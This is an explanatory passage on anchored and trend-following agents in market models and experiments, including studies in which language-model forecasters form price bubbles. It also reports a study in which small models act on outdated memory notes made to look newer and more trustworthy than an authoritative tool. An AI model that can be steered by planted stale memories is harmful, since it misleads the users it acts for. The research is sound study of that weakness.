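An AI agent that sits on a panel or checks documents has no funds to lose, but its influence on the group still depends on something, which could be a budget of computing time or messages, a weight in the group's vote, or its place in the system. These are like capital only by analogy, since the market models in this section contain no such agents. The analogy is most useful where an agent's resources shrink after it disagrees with the others.

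Suppose four of ten agents on a panel are anchored, and the system halves an agent's voting weight each time that agent votes against the majority. The anchored agents start with 40% of the vote. After being outvoted once they have 25%, and after a second time about 14%. At first they needed two converts to win a vote, but now they need three. As in Shleifer and Vishny's model, they lose influence because the group is wrong, and this makes the group's mistake harder to correct.

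A limited budget can make an anchored agent hold back even if nobody punishes it. If it can send only ten messages, it may save some in case the group's error gets worse, just as the cautious arbitrageurs kept some of their money at date 1. The agent then does less to counter the first error.

The risk of replacement is the closest parallel. Shleifer and Vishny describe a boss who is unsure of a subordinate's ability and closes a losing position before it can be proved right or wrong. The operator of an AI system could do the same by scoring agents every week on how often they agree with the consensus and replacing the lowest scorers. An agent that correctly resisted a month-long error would then be replaced before the error ended.

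The analogy is weaker for recovery. If Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs survive until date 3, they profit when the price becomes correct, and their funds grow again. A panel member who has lost voting weight doesn't regain it when the group discovers the truth, unless the designer has included a rule to restore it.

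## Why an anchored agent may become a trend follower

After a losing streak, an anchored agent can lose its money or its clients. It can also stop checking the facts and follow the trend instead. If agents can change rules like this, the anchored share depends on past price movements, and a population that starts with enough anchored agents may end up with too few.

### Choosing a rule by its latest profit

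Brock and Hommes let agents change forecasting rules every period. They compare what each rule earned last time, and most of them pick the one that earned more. Some misjudge the profits and pick the other. The anchored share is then

*n* = 1/(1 + exp(b × (trend followers' profit − anchored agents' profit)))

where b now stands for the switching sensitivity, or how strongly agents respond to a difference in profit. If b is 0, they ignore profits and split evenly. If the anchored agents earned $1 more, 73% of the population is anchored in the next period when b is 1, and more than 99% when b is 5.

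Reading a company's accounts takes work, while anyone can see the last price for free. Anchored agents therefore pay a cost C each period. When the price is correct, trend followers have no deviation to extrapolate, so both rules give the same forecast and earn the same amount before costs. The only difference in profit is C, and the share becomes

*n* = 1/(1 + exp(bC))

The anchored share is below one half whenever checking costs anything and agents respond to profit. With 5% interest and a trend factor of 1.5, the price is stable only if at least 30% of agents are anchored, and the share drops below that once bC exceeds about 0.85. Checking can therefore cost up to about 85 cents per period before the market becomes unstable if b is 1, but only 17 cents if b is 5.

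Agents that are better at spotting the more profitable rule make this market less stable. When b is low, many agents pay for checking by mistake, which keeps the price near value. If the trend factor is more than twice R, the required share of anchored agents is above one half, so even free checking doesn't attract enough of them when the price is correct.

People chase recent profits. Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance*, cite data showing that new participants in Vanguard retirement plans put 58% of their money into stocks in 1992, 74% in 2000 after years of rising prices, and 54% in 2002 after the crash.

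### A bubble that brings anchored agents back

Hommes and Wagener work through an example with an interest rate of 10%, a trend factor of 1.2, a checking cost of 1 and a switching sensitivity of 3.6. At least 8.3% of agents must be anchored for the price to be stable, but only 2.7% are anchored when the price is correct.

The table shows one bubble, calculated from the model's equations without noise. The model's unit of price is arbitrary. This example uses a unit of $10 and a stock worth $100.

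| Periods from the peak | Price | Anchored share |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | $113.2 | 3.4% |
| −5 | $116.7 | 4.4% |
| 0 | $118.7 | 8.3% |
| +2 | $116.8 | 15.5% |
| +3 | $113.3 | 27% |
| +4 | $105.5 | 62% |
| +5 | $100.3 | 95% |
| +7 | $100.2 | 2.7% |

While the price is close to $100, checking looks like a waste of money. Hardly anyone does it, so any small error grows by about 6% per period. Trend followers hold the overpriced stock during this time and earn slightly less than the 10% they would have earned on cash. This shortfall grows roughly with the square of the error, because a larger error makes them hold more stock and lose more on each share. For a long time, the shortfall is smaller than the cost of checking.

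Once the error is large enough, more agents start checking and the price stops rising. The trend followers' losses then grow much larger, so most of them switch within a few periods and the price falls almost to $100. Checking then earns nothing more, and two periods later nearly all the anchored agents have become trend followers. The next bubble takes about 80 periods to build, or less if noise pushes the price away from value sooner.

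A single measurement of this population could give an anchored share of 3% or 95%. The high figure comes at the end of a crash, so it is a poor guide to how well the population will resist the next bubble.

When agents are less sensitive, with b between about 2.4 and 3.3, the price settles at the wrong level instead of cycling. At b = 3, it stays about $13 too high or too low. With an error of this size, anchored agents earn just enough to keep their share at 8.3%, which stops the error from growing but can't remove it.

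### Bubbles that pay the trend followers

Large errors don't always make checking profitable again. In the example, trend followers lose money because the overpricing grows at a lower rate than the interest rate on cash. If it grew faster than that, they would make money, and more agents would become trend followers.

The outcome depends on whether the trend factor g is above R². When nearly everyone follows the trend, the error grows by a factor of g/R each period, and holding the stock beats cash if that factor is greater than R. Hommes and Wagener warn that prices may then go to infinity. In the market with 5% interest, R² is about 1.10, so the trend factor of 1.5 is well above the limit. By the model's equations, once bC exceeds about 1.02, even a small error grows faster than interest, and the anchored agents become trend followers and never switch back.

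This is a serious problem for AI agents that trade every few minutes, because R and R² are then both very close to 1. Almost any trend factor high enough to make the price unstable is also high enough to make the bubble profitable. The bubble then has to end for some other reason, such as trend followers running out of money or no longer trusting a price far above value.

Markets where mistakes always cost money are safer. Hommes describes a 1997 model by Brock and Hommes in which farmers decide how much to plant. They can buy a perfect forecast of the next price or assume for free that it will equal the last one. The perfect forecast's advantage grows with the square of the price change, so a large swing always makes the forecast more attractive. If the forecast is free, at least half the farmers use it and the price always settles. With the paper's example settings, about 31% of farmers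 need to use it for the price to settle, and the price starts to swing once bC exceeds about 0.77.

In the stock market model, free information doesn't guarantee stability. Hommes and Wagener give an example with anchored agents, optimists who always expect a price above value, and equally biased pessimists. The price still cycles around value when agents respond strongly enough to the last period's profits. As the switching sensitivity grows without limit, the three groups' average profits become equal, so agents have no lasting financial reason to prefer the correct forecast.

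In another of their examples, an agent that always used the anchored rule would grow richer over time, while one that always followed the trend would grow poorer. Agents still keep leaving the anchored rule, because trend following earns more while a bubble lasts and the agents look only at the last period. Hommes and Wagener report that in the market with costly checking, trend followers survive and the price can stay wrong even when agents have a longer memory.

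### Who pays for checking

Even fully rational traders have reason to stop checking the facts if they can't recover the cost. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) point out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that if prices always reflected all available information, nobody could profit from collecting it. Traders would then stop paying for it, and prices could no longer reflect it. The paper's solution is an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices only partly reflect what informed traders know, leaving enough profit to cover the cost of becoming informed.

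Suppose an anchored agent sells one share for every dollar of overpricing, and the price returns to value in the next period. If the price is $2 above value, the agent sells two shares and earns $2 on each, for a total of $4. If checking the value costs $4, the agent breaks even only when the gap between price and value is typically about $2. Cutting the cost to $1 lowers the break-even gap to $1. Because profit grows with the square of the gap, cutting the cost to a hundredth would reduce the break-even gap only to a tenth.

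Cheap AI agents could therefore bring prices much closer to value without making them exact. The paradox also depends on agents having to earn back the cost of checking. If an operator runs an anchored agent as a public service and covers its costs no matter what it earns, the agent has no financial reason to stop checking when the price is correct.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's equilibrium, the price error stays just large enough for the profit from trading on it to cover the cost of checking. Brock and Hommes' agents react to past profits, so they can start checking too late and stop too early. The average error might be large enough to cover the cost of checking in both markets, but only Brock and Hommes' market has bubbles.

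### Switching by contact

Agents may also change rules because they meet an agent that uses a different one. Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, based a model of this on the behavior of ants. Biologists had been puzzled that ants with two identical food sources crowded around one, then later turned to the other. In Kirman's model, each ant sometimes changes source on its own and sometimes follows another ant it meets.

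*Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (2008) applies the same rule to traders who are either fundamentalists or chartists. When traders rarely switch on their own, nearly all of them are in the same group most of the time, and occasionally the majority moves to the other group. This happens even when neither group earns more.

Small populations are especially prone to these swings. When an anchored agent meets a trend follower, either is equally likely to convert the other, so meetings don't favour one side on average. Each conversion still moves the share of anchored agents randomly up or down, by 10 percentage points in a group of ten but only 0.1 points in a group of a thousand. Spontaneous switching pulls the share back toward one half, equally strongly in groups of any size. In a small group, the random movements overwhelm this pull and carry the share to one extreme. The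 group then stays there for a while, because agents who all use the same rule can't convert each other.

Small groups of agents swing between near-unanimous states, while larger groups tend to stay mixed. In *How many more is different?*, Calvert, Richa and Randall (2025) calculate the group size at which this changes as roughly one more than the ratio of the rate at which agents recruit each other to the rate at which they switch on their own. If each agent meets another once per period and has a 2% chance of switching spontaneously, the change happens at about 50 agents.

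*Schrödinger's ants* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) shows that the time between swings depends only on the rate of spontaneous switching, so stronger recruitment doesn't make them more frequent. In a unanimous group of 20 with the 2% rate, a dissenter appears about every two and a half periods and has roughly a one in twenty chance of winning over the whole group, so the group changes sides about every 50 periods. In a group of 40, dissenters appear twice as often but are half as likely to succeed, so the time between swings stays about the same.

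A larger population helps reduce the swings only if each agent's number of contacts stays about the same. *Control of the socio-economic systems using herding interactions* (2013) describes two versions of Kirman's model that scale recruitment differently and behave very differently in large populations. If every agent can recruit every other at a fixed rate, adding agents also adds contacts, and the swings can continue in a population of any size. AI agents that all read the same message board may be closer to this case than Kirman's ants, which meet one at a time.

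Contact and profit can work together. *Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market* (Lux and Marchesi, 1999) simulates fundamentalists alongside noise traders who are either optimistic or pessimistic. News about the asset's value arrives at random, without busy or quiet spells, but the price has both. Extreme price changes are also common, and a change twice as large is only about six times rarer. Because the traders themselves can cause sudden turbulence, it is weak evidence that something has happened to the asset.

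### A few agents that never switch

Researchers call agents that never change sides "zealots", whether or not those agents are right. Khalil, San Miguel and Toral (2017) add zealots to Kirman's model in *Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model*. They find that one zealot on each side, visible to everyone, is enough to make an even split the most likely state instead of near-unanimity.

Zealots, agents that never switch, pull the population toward their side. Suppose a market needs 30% of its agents to be anchored, and has 100 agents that can switch and copy others 1,000 times as readily as they switch on their own. By Khalil and colleagues' equations, the anchored share averages 50% but is below 30% about 46% of the time. Adding one permanently anchored agent, about 1% of the population, raises the average to 92% and reduces the time below 30% to about 3%.

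The effect depends on the zealots' share of the population rather than their number. Among 1,000 agents, one anchored zealot raises the average anchored share to only 67%, while ten raise it to 92%. If the group of 100 also includes one permanent trend follower, the average falls back to 50%, and the anchored share is below 30% about 29% of the time.

Spontaneous switching makes zealots less effective. In a group of 100 with the 2% rate from the earlier example, one anchored zealot raises the average only to about 60%, and ten raise it to 85%. Khalil and colleagues find that the swings between near-unanimous states can return when only part of the population can see the zealots.

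These numbers are probably too optimistic for a market. The agents in Kirman's model don't look at profits, so a zealot that has lost money for a year is as persuasive as a successful trend follower. In Brock and Hommes' model, a permanently anchored agent adds to the anchored share but doesn't recruit anyone directly. It can even discourage others from checking the asset's value, because it keeps the price closer to that value and reduces the profit from doing so.

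### Do language models switch as these theories predict?

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, tested whether language-model traders change style for the reasons that economists propose. In each simulation, 32 agents traded five US stocks through 2024. Half started as fundamental traders, using company accounts, and half as technical traders, using past prices and volumes. Every ten trading days, each agent decided whether to switch styles after seeing its own profit, what the other style would have earned, and how many agents used each style.

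The researchers wrote up to four traits into each agent's instructions. Loss aversion should make an agent keep its style after a bad spell, and herding should draw it to the more popular style. Sensitivity to wealth differences should make it switch when the other style has earned more, as in Brock and Hommes' model. Sensitivity to mispricing should move it toward fundamental trading when prices are far from value. The 32 agents covered every combination of traits and starting styles.

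To test herding, Li and colleagues compared the 16 agents with that trait to the 16 without it. Whenever an agent switched, they recorded the share of the population already using its new style, then averaged these shares for each agent. Pairing every agent in one group with every agent in the other gives 256 pairs. If the instruction had no effect, the herding agent should have the higher score in about half of them. The other traits had their own scores, and the table gives the results for all four:

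| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen 2.5 72B | Rule-based traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 84% | 79% | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| Herding | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68% | 81% |
| Wealth differences | 68% | 59% | 51% | 51% | 93% |
| Mispricing | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 72% |

Loss aversion had a clear effect in all four language models. Herding was statistically significant only in Qwen, and wealth differences only in GPT-4o-mini, each with a p-value of 0.04. Mispricing was not significant in any model. Simple rule-based traders passed all four tests, so the method can detect these effects when they are strong.

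The two isolated successes may be luck. Even if none of the effects were real, the twelve tests that exclude loss aversion would have about a 12% chance of producing at least two significant results. The failed tests could easily have missed moderate effects, because with 16 agents in each group, an effect has to show up in about 67% of pairs to be significant.

The mispricing result is the most relevant to anchoring but the hardest to interpret. Li and colleagues measured mispricing by how badly a simple valuation formula predicted each stock's return over the next 20 days. The agents couldn't see those returns, so an agent that sensibly moved to fundamental trading because a stock looked expensive might get a low score.

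The tests measure how much an instruction changes an agent's behavior, not how strongly the agent responds to profits without it, so they also don't show that these models have a low switching sensitivity. If both groups chased profits equally, the wealth test would find no difference between them, even if b were high.

The loss-aversion result suggests that instructions can make agents stick with a style, as Lopez-Lira's agents did. The simulation can't show how this would affect prices, or whether switching styles could start or end a bubble, because its agents traded at real 2024 prices and couldn't move them.

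## Laboratory markets with fixed and adaptable anchored agents

Cars Hommes and his co-authors designed a laboratory market in which the agents' own forecasts set the price, so an agent that changes its forecast also changes the price. Researchers have run it with people, programs and language models. Their results can be used to compare fixed anchored agents, which always forecast the fundamental value, with adaptable ones, which start at that value but can abandon it.

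### A price made of forecasts

Six forecasters each advise a pension fund for 50 periods. A fund buys more stock when its adviser expects a higher price, and a computer does the trading. In the simplest version, the price is

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 is one plus the interest rate, which together make the stock worth 60. As in other stock-like markets, when agents share a forecast, the actual price comes out close to it.

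Forecasters predict the price two periods after the last one they have seen. In period 10, for example, they know the prices up to period 9 and have to predict the price in period 11. They also know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can work out the value. The experimenters don't tell them the price formula, how many other forecasters there are or what the others predict.

Pay depends only on forecast accuracy. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, an error of 5 earns 637, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing. A forecaster that always says 60 earns nothing while the price is above 67. A trader who sells an overpriced stock can profit when the price falls, but this forecaster is never paid for having been right about the value. It also keeps its influence, because its forecast counts for one sixth of the average regardless of what it earns.

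### People with and without programmed anchored agents

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2005), in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments*, ran the market with six people and some programmed traders, or robots, that always forecast 60. Anufriev and Hommes (2009), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes*, give the rule for the robots' weight:

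*n* = 1 − exp(−|last price − 60|/200)

The robots had 2.5% of the weight when the last price was 5 away from value, 9.5% at 20 away and 18% at 40 away, and the six people shared the rest equally. *The Heterogeneous Expectations Hypothesis* (Hommes, 2010) explains that the robots' rising weight imitates a market in which more traders expect a correction as the mispricing grows. Anufriev and Hommes say the robots' weight never passed 20%, while Hommes' later survey gives the limit as 25%.

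None of the seven markets had a very large bubble, but the people didn't learn to forecast 60 either. In two markets, the price moved slowly toward value and stayed below it. In two others it oscillated until the end, and in another two its large swings gradually faded. The last market is hard to classify because the price suddenly fell in period 40, probably after a participant's typing error.

In 2008 the same four researchers published an experiment without robots. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019) report in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* that five of the 2008 experiment's six markets had very large bubbles, with the price rising to as much as fifteen times value. The bubbles burst only when forecasts reached an upper limit of 1,000, and the price didn't settle at 60 afterwards.

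The difference can't be credited to the robots alone, because the 2005 experiment also limited forecasts to 100. Even if all six people had forecast 100 and the robots had been absent, the price would have been only about 98, so a bubble of five times value was impossible with or without robots. Bao and colleagues name both the robots and the limit as reasons why large bubbles didn't form. The 2005 market also had small random shocks to the price, which the 2008 design lacked, but these are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

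Simulations separate the two explanations better. The strongest trend followers in the 2005 experiment forecast the last price plus 1.3 times its last change. If everyone uses this rule and there are no robots, price swings around value grow by about 11% per period indefinitely. When Anufriev and Hommes added the robots, without limiting forecasts in their equations, the swings grew at first and then settled into a lasting cycle.

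The robots couldn't prevent the cycle because they have almost no weight when the price is near fundamental value. With or without robots, a small error dies out if people extrapolate less than 1.05 times the last price change and grows if they extrapolate more. The same pattern appears in Kurth and colleagues' model with the cubic term, where anchored agents stop large errors but not small ones.

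### Fifteen language models, each among its own copies

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena and colleagues replaced the people in the 2008 market with language models and kept the instructions almost unchanged. There were no robots. The limit on forecasts was again 1,000, and agents learned about it only if they tried to exceed it. Each agent could see all past prices, its own past forecasts and its explanations for the last two.

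The researchers first tested 15 models separately, with six copies of one model in each market. Five models formed bubbles, three priced the stock at or very near 60, and seven did neither. The table shows the first two groups and the people from 2008, with the paper's percentage measures converted into prices. The last two columns show how many periods the first bubble took to peak and then to lose half its peak price.

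| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Periods to peak | Periods to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
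| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 | – | – |

The other seven models avoided bubbles without being well anchored. GPT-4o Mini was the worst, with an average price of about 76. In each of the seven, at least 79% of the agents made forecasts that were biased according to a standard statistical test. Their markets were fairly calm mostly because the agents extrapolated too weakly to start a bubble.

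Saxena and colleagues conclude that bubbles need agents of middling ability that extrapolate aggressively. Weak models don't spot accelerating trends, and the strongest ones tend to calculate the fundamental value of 60 and forecast that. The researchers measured ability with three benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding, and aggressiveness by showing every model the same gently accelerating prices, from 53.65 to 67.47, and asking it to forecast the next price.

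More reasoning can make an agent less well anchored. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. All 20 markets had bubbles with reasoning on, compared with none of 40 with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the agents to look for quadratic, exponential and similar trends, 52% of another 40 markets had bubbles. The model had the same information about dividends and interest in each case, so the difference came from how it used past prices.

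### Six different models in one market

The next market had one agent from each of six models. Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had always formed bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had forecast 60 or close to it. R1-Llama and Gemma had stayed near 60 on average, but with biased forecasts.

A third of this population was anchored by its earlier record, and only a third was prone to bubbles. In the fixed-share model of Brock and Hommes, a third would be enough to stabilize a market with 5% interest and a trend factor of 1.5. Yet 26 of the 50 runs had bubbles:

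| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No bubble, little volatility | 30% |
| No bubble, some volatility | 18% |
| Bubble, volatile mainly in the first 25 periods | 30% |
| Bubble, volatile mainly in the last 25 periods | 12% |
| Bubble, volatile throughout | 10% |

Based on 50 runs, the true frequency of bubbles is plausibly between about 39% and 65%. Randomness in the models' answers doesn't seem to be the main reason outcomes varied. When Saxena and colleagues reduced that randomness, bubbles still formed in 55% of 20 runs at the lowest setting and 41% of 17 runs at a middle one.

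In six of the 50 runs, a bubble formed in the second half after a relatively calm first half. A test that stopped after 25 periods would probably have passed those populations, which makes late bubbles a particular problem for anyone testing a population before using it. None of the 37 runs where answers were less random had a late bubble, so these bubbles may depend on an occasional odd forecast that starts a trend.

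The agents also influenced each other through the price. Saxena and colleagues split the squared forecast error into a part from disagreement among agents and a part from error in their average forecast. The second part made up 41% of the total, so agents that had behaved very differently among their own copies were now making some of the same mistakes at the same time.

### If the two anchored models had stayed at 60

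At least one of the two anchored models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, must have raised its forecast, because prices went higher than they could have if both had always forecast 60. Even if the other four agents had all forecast the maximum of 1,000, the average forecast would have been about 687 and the price about 657. Saxena and colleagues put this limit at 654.5 and report that actual prices went well above it.

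The same calculation works for any number of fixed anchored agents. The last column shows the average forecast the other agents would need to make to hold the price at 300, the level above which Saxena and colleagues count a bubble.

| Agents that always forecast 60 | Highest possible price | Forecast the others need for a price of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 955 | 312 |
| 1 of 6 | 806 | 362 |
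| 2 of 6 | 657 | 438 |
| 3 of 6 | 508 | 564 |
| 4 of 6 | 358 | 816 |
| 5 of 6 | 209 | impossible |

At least five of the six agents would have to be fixed anchored agents to make a bubble arithmetically impossible. With two, the other four could still push the price to almost eleven times the asset's value. Having fewer than five therefore limits the size of a bubble but does not necessarily prevent it.

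In practice, two fixed anchored agents might do much better than the limit suggests, because they make the other agents' forecasts harder to fulfil. Without fixed anchored agents, everyone's forecasts can come true during a bubble if the overpricing grows by 5% per period. With two, the overpricing would have to grow by about 58% per period for the other four agents' forecasts to come true. A bubble growing that fast would hit the limit on forecasts within a few periods of becoming noticeable.

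Fixed anchored agents can also stop a bubble from starting. If the other agents add 1.3 times the last price change, as the strongest trend followers of 2005 did, one fixed agent in six cuts the growth of the swings from 11% to under 2% per period, and two make the swings shrink by about 9% per period. Under this rule, fixed agents need at least a 19% share to stop the swings from growing. But Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think often extrapolate more strongly than this, so two fixed agents might not have been enough in the mixed market.

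The 2005 robots would have been much stronger than two fixed agents in a large bubble. At a price of 300, their rule would give them 70% of the weight, and the other forecasters would have to expect a price of about 897 to keep the price at 300. Such a rule needs little anchored weight in normal times, but it sets that weight from the last price. If the price jumped from 60 to several hundred, the robots would have no weight during the jump and would bring the price down only afterwards.

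Saxena and colleagues didn't run the mixed market with agents forced to forecast 60, so we don't know how many of the 26 bubbles two fixed agents would have prevented. We do know how far they would have limited the price.

### One frontier model among five trend followers

Saxena and colleagues tested how an anchored model adapts by putting one frontier model in a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, but then abandoned that forecast and followed the trend, as agents do in Brock and Hommes' switching model when another rule has recently worked better. All of these markets had bubbles.

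A person did something similar in the 2005 experiment. Participant 3 in the first group forecast the fundamental value of 60 for four periods, but most of the others expected less and the price was well below 60. The participant then switched to extrapolating price changes. Anufriev and Hommes estimate that the participant's later forecasts added the last price change to the midpoint between 60 and the last price, so the fundamental value still had some influence.

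The two frontier models adapted differently. GPT-5 Mini blended the fundamental value with the trend, then switched entirely to extrapolation. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to work out how the other agents were forecasting, predict their next forecasts and base its own on those predictions. The table compares their markets with one made up only of Qwen3-14B agents. Earnings are average points per period, out of a possible 1,300.

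| Sixth agent | Its earnings | Average earnings of the five Qwen agents | Periods to peak | Periods to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

With Gemini-3-Flash, the bubble grew slightly faster than with six Qwen agents and lost half its height in about two thirds of the time. With GPT-5 Mini, the bubble took about 40% longer to reach its peak. These are differences in speed, not in how close the price stayed to 60. A slower bubble leaves more time to respond but can also keep the price wrong for longer.

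Gemini-3-Flash was both the more profitable and the more destabilizing of the two models. It earned more than the Qwen agents in its market, while GPT-5 Mini earned less than those in its own. An owner choosing between them on earnings would therefore pick the model that makes the swings larger.

Gemini-3-Flash also had an unfair advantage, because its training data probably covered this kind of experiment. Its explanations sometimes included the price formula, which was not in its instructions. When Saxena and colleagues showed the instructions to the models and asked where they came from, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 identified the 2008 paper. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of recognizing it.

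This makes it harder to tell how Gemini-3-Flash would do in an unfamiliar market, but memory of the paper can't easily explain its forecasts, because the paper's main finding is that people produce bubbles and six copies of Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout. None of the models guessed that the human bubbles had approached 1,000.

The experimenters told the agents to predict the price, and 60 was a bad prediction with five trend followers in the market, so following the trend wasn't a mistake by that standard. Gemini-3-Flash was predicting what the others would do both when it accurately forecast 60 among its own copies and when it profitably followed the trend here. An agent that forecasts the right value in a calm market may therefore only be matching the other agents' forecasts.

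Research on people suggests that good reasoners may be especially prone to this. *It is not just confusion! Strategic uncertainty in an experimental asset market* (Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa, 2013) compared people's first price forecasts in markets with five other people and in markets with five computer traders. Uncertainty about what other people would do accounted for about half of the typical forecast's distance from value. Its effect was larger among people with perfect scores on a short reasoning test and not significant among those with low scores. The frontier models differ in that they began at 60 and moved only after seeing prices.

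### Larger groups and different rewards

In a market of only six agents, one odd forecast can start a trend. Human experiments suggest that adding forecasters doesn't stabilize the market. Bao and colleagues ran the 2008 design with 21 to 32 people per market, and six of the seven markets had large bubbles, which formed faster than in the groups of six. Individual errors didn't cancel out because people coordinated on following the trend.

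Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2018) tested markets of up to about 100 people in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments* and found no substantial difference from markets of six. Some markets of each size were stable, and others had very large bubbles.

That experiment also tested a weak form of anchoring. When the price was more than three times the value, each participant had a 25% chance per period of seeing the message "Experts say the stock market is overvalued." People who saw it raised their forecasts less than people who didn't. In some markets the message helped bring the price back toward value, but in others the bubble continued until forecasts reached 1,000. The message gave no figure for the value, and participants could ignore it, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if a quarter of the agents had been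 fixed and anchored.

The effect of a larger group is still unknown for language models. A fixed share of agents that always forecast 60 would limit the price equally in a group of six or 600, because their effect depends only on their share of the average. A single adaptable agent would have much less influence in a group of 600, but hundreds of copies of Gemini-3-Flash might all start following the trend at the same time.

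The choice of models also limits the results. All 15 models are old by late 2026 standards, and Saxena and colleagues tried only one mix of six models. A stronger model might recognize a bubble sooner, but it might also be better at predicting the other agents and profiting from them. *Machine Spirits* gives one example of each tendency among adaptable models, too few to tell which will become more common.

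The market rule probably makes bubbles form more easily than in some other settings. With interest at 5%, nearly any shared forecast comes close to fulfilling itself, and paying agents for accuracy gives them a reason to share it. Paying them for trading profits instead would let an anchored agent earn something from a crash. But in Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz's *Bubble Formation and (In)Efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, the price strayed further from value when people chose how much to buy or sell than when they only forecast the price.

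## Anchored agents that share a mistake

An agent that always trades on an asset's value won't follow a trend, but it may have the value wrong. In Brock and Hommes' market with 5% interest and a trend factor of 1.5, suppose every anchored agent misreads the same accounts and forecasts $105 for a stock worth $100. The price still stops running away once more than 30% of agents are anchored, the same threshold as without the mistake. But it settles about $13 too high when 40% are anchored, $6 too high when 65% are, and $5 too high when all are. Adding anchored agents reduces the error because fewer trend followers remain to magnify it, but it can't bring the price back to $100.

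A population's accuracy therefore also depends on where its anchored agents get their facts and whether those agents are all wrong at the same time.

### What an anchor requires

An agent anchored to a verified fact needs a source for the fact, a check on that source, and a way to notice when either has failed. In the laboratory markets, the experimenters supplied a dividend and an interest rate that never changed, so agents needed only the source. In a real market, an agent might get a stock's value from a data service, check it against the company's published accounts, and stop trading if the two disagree or the accounts are too old.

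Suppose the company cuts its dividend and the stock is now worth $60, but the data service still reports $100. If the stock trades at $80, an agent that relies on the service buys and pushes the price further from the true value. The agent responds to the gap between the price and the reported value, as an anchored agent should, so its trading style doesn't reveal the error.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave outdated facts to four small Qwen3 models. In some tasks, such as booking a user's usual airline, the prompt contained nothing more recent, and the models acted on the old fact 92% to 100% of the time. In other tasks, the prompt also gave the current value from an authoritative tool, such as a calendar. The largest model ignored a plain outdated note every time in these tasks. But when the researchers made the note look newer than the calendar entry, and more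 trustworthy in other ways, the largest model followed it in up to 100% of cases, and the smallest in at most 63%. The larger models could read the dates correctly and relied on them more, so a wrong date misled them more.

An expired fact is even harder to notice when nothing directly contradicts it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later event implicitly invalidates an earlier memory. Hu and Ramachandran report that the best model scored 55.2% on them.

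When other sources dispute a stored value that is correct, the agent should do the opposite and keep it. An agent that always keeps its stored value will resist false commentary but miss real news, while one that always accepts the latest claim will pick up real news but also accept false commentary. To handle both cases, an agent has to check something outside the dispute, such as the accounts.

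Consulting more reports doesn't help if they all come from one place. If a claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand, and each report on it is right 70% of the time, three independent reports that agree justify 93% confidence, but three copies of one report justify only 70%. Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet.

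They also showed language models 80 false claims about invented people, so that the reports were the only evidence. The table gives the share of these claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
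| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, which made it more cautious but not more accurate, because the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones.

An agent usually has to work out which reports are copies. The detector that Metales and colleagues used for the news articles caught 92% of lightly edited reprints. They also had three language models each rewrite the same 200 articles, and the detector caught none of the rewrites. A hundred anchored agents could therefore each require two matching reports and still all depend on a single source.

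A language model is also unreliable at catching mistakes it would make itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models adopt a source's error more often when that error matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. It concludes that tests using arbitrary wrong values can miss the most dangerous case.

### Why adding agents stops helping

Suppose *N* anchored agents each estimate a stock's value. Each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error adds up the *N* agents' own variances and the covariances of all *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, then divides by *N*²:

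variance of the average error = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

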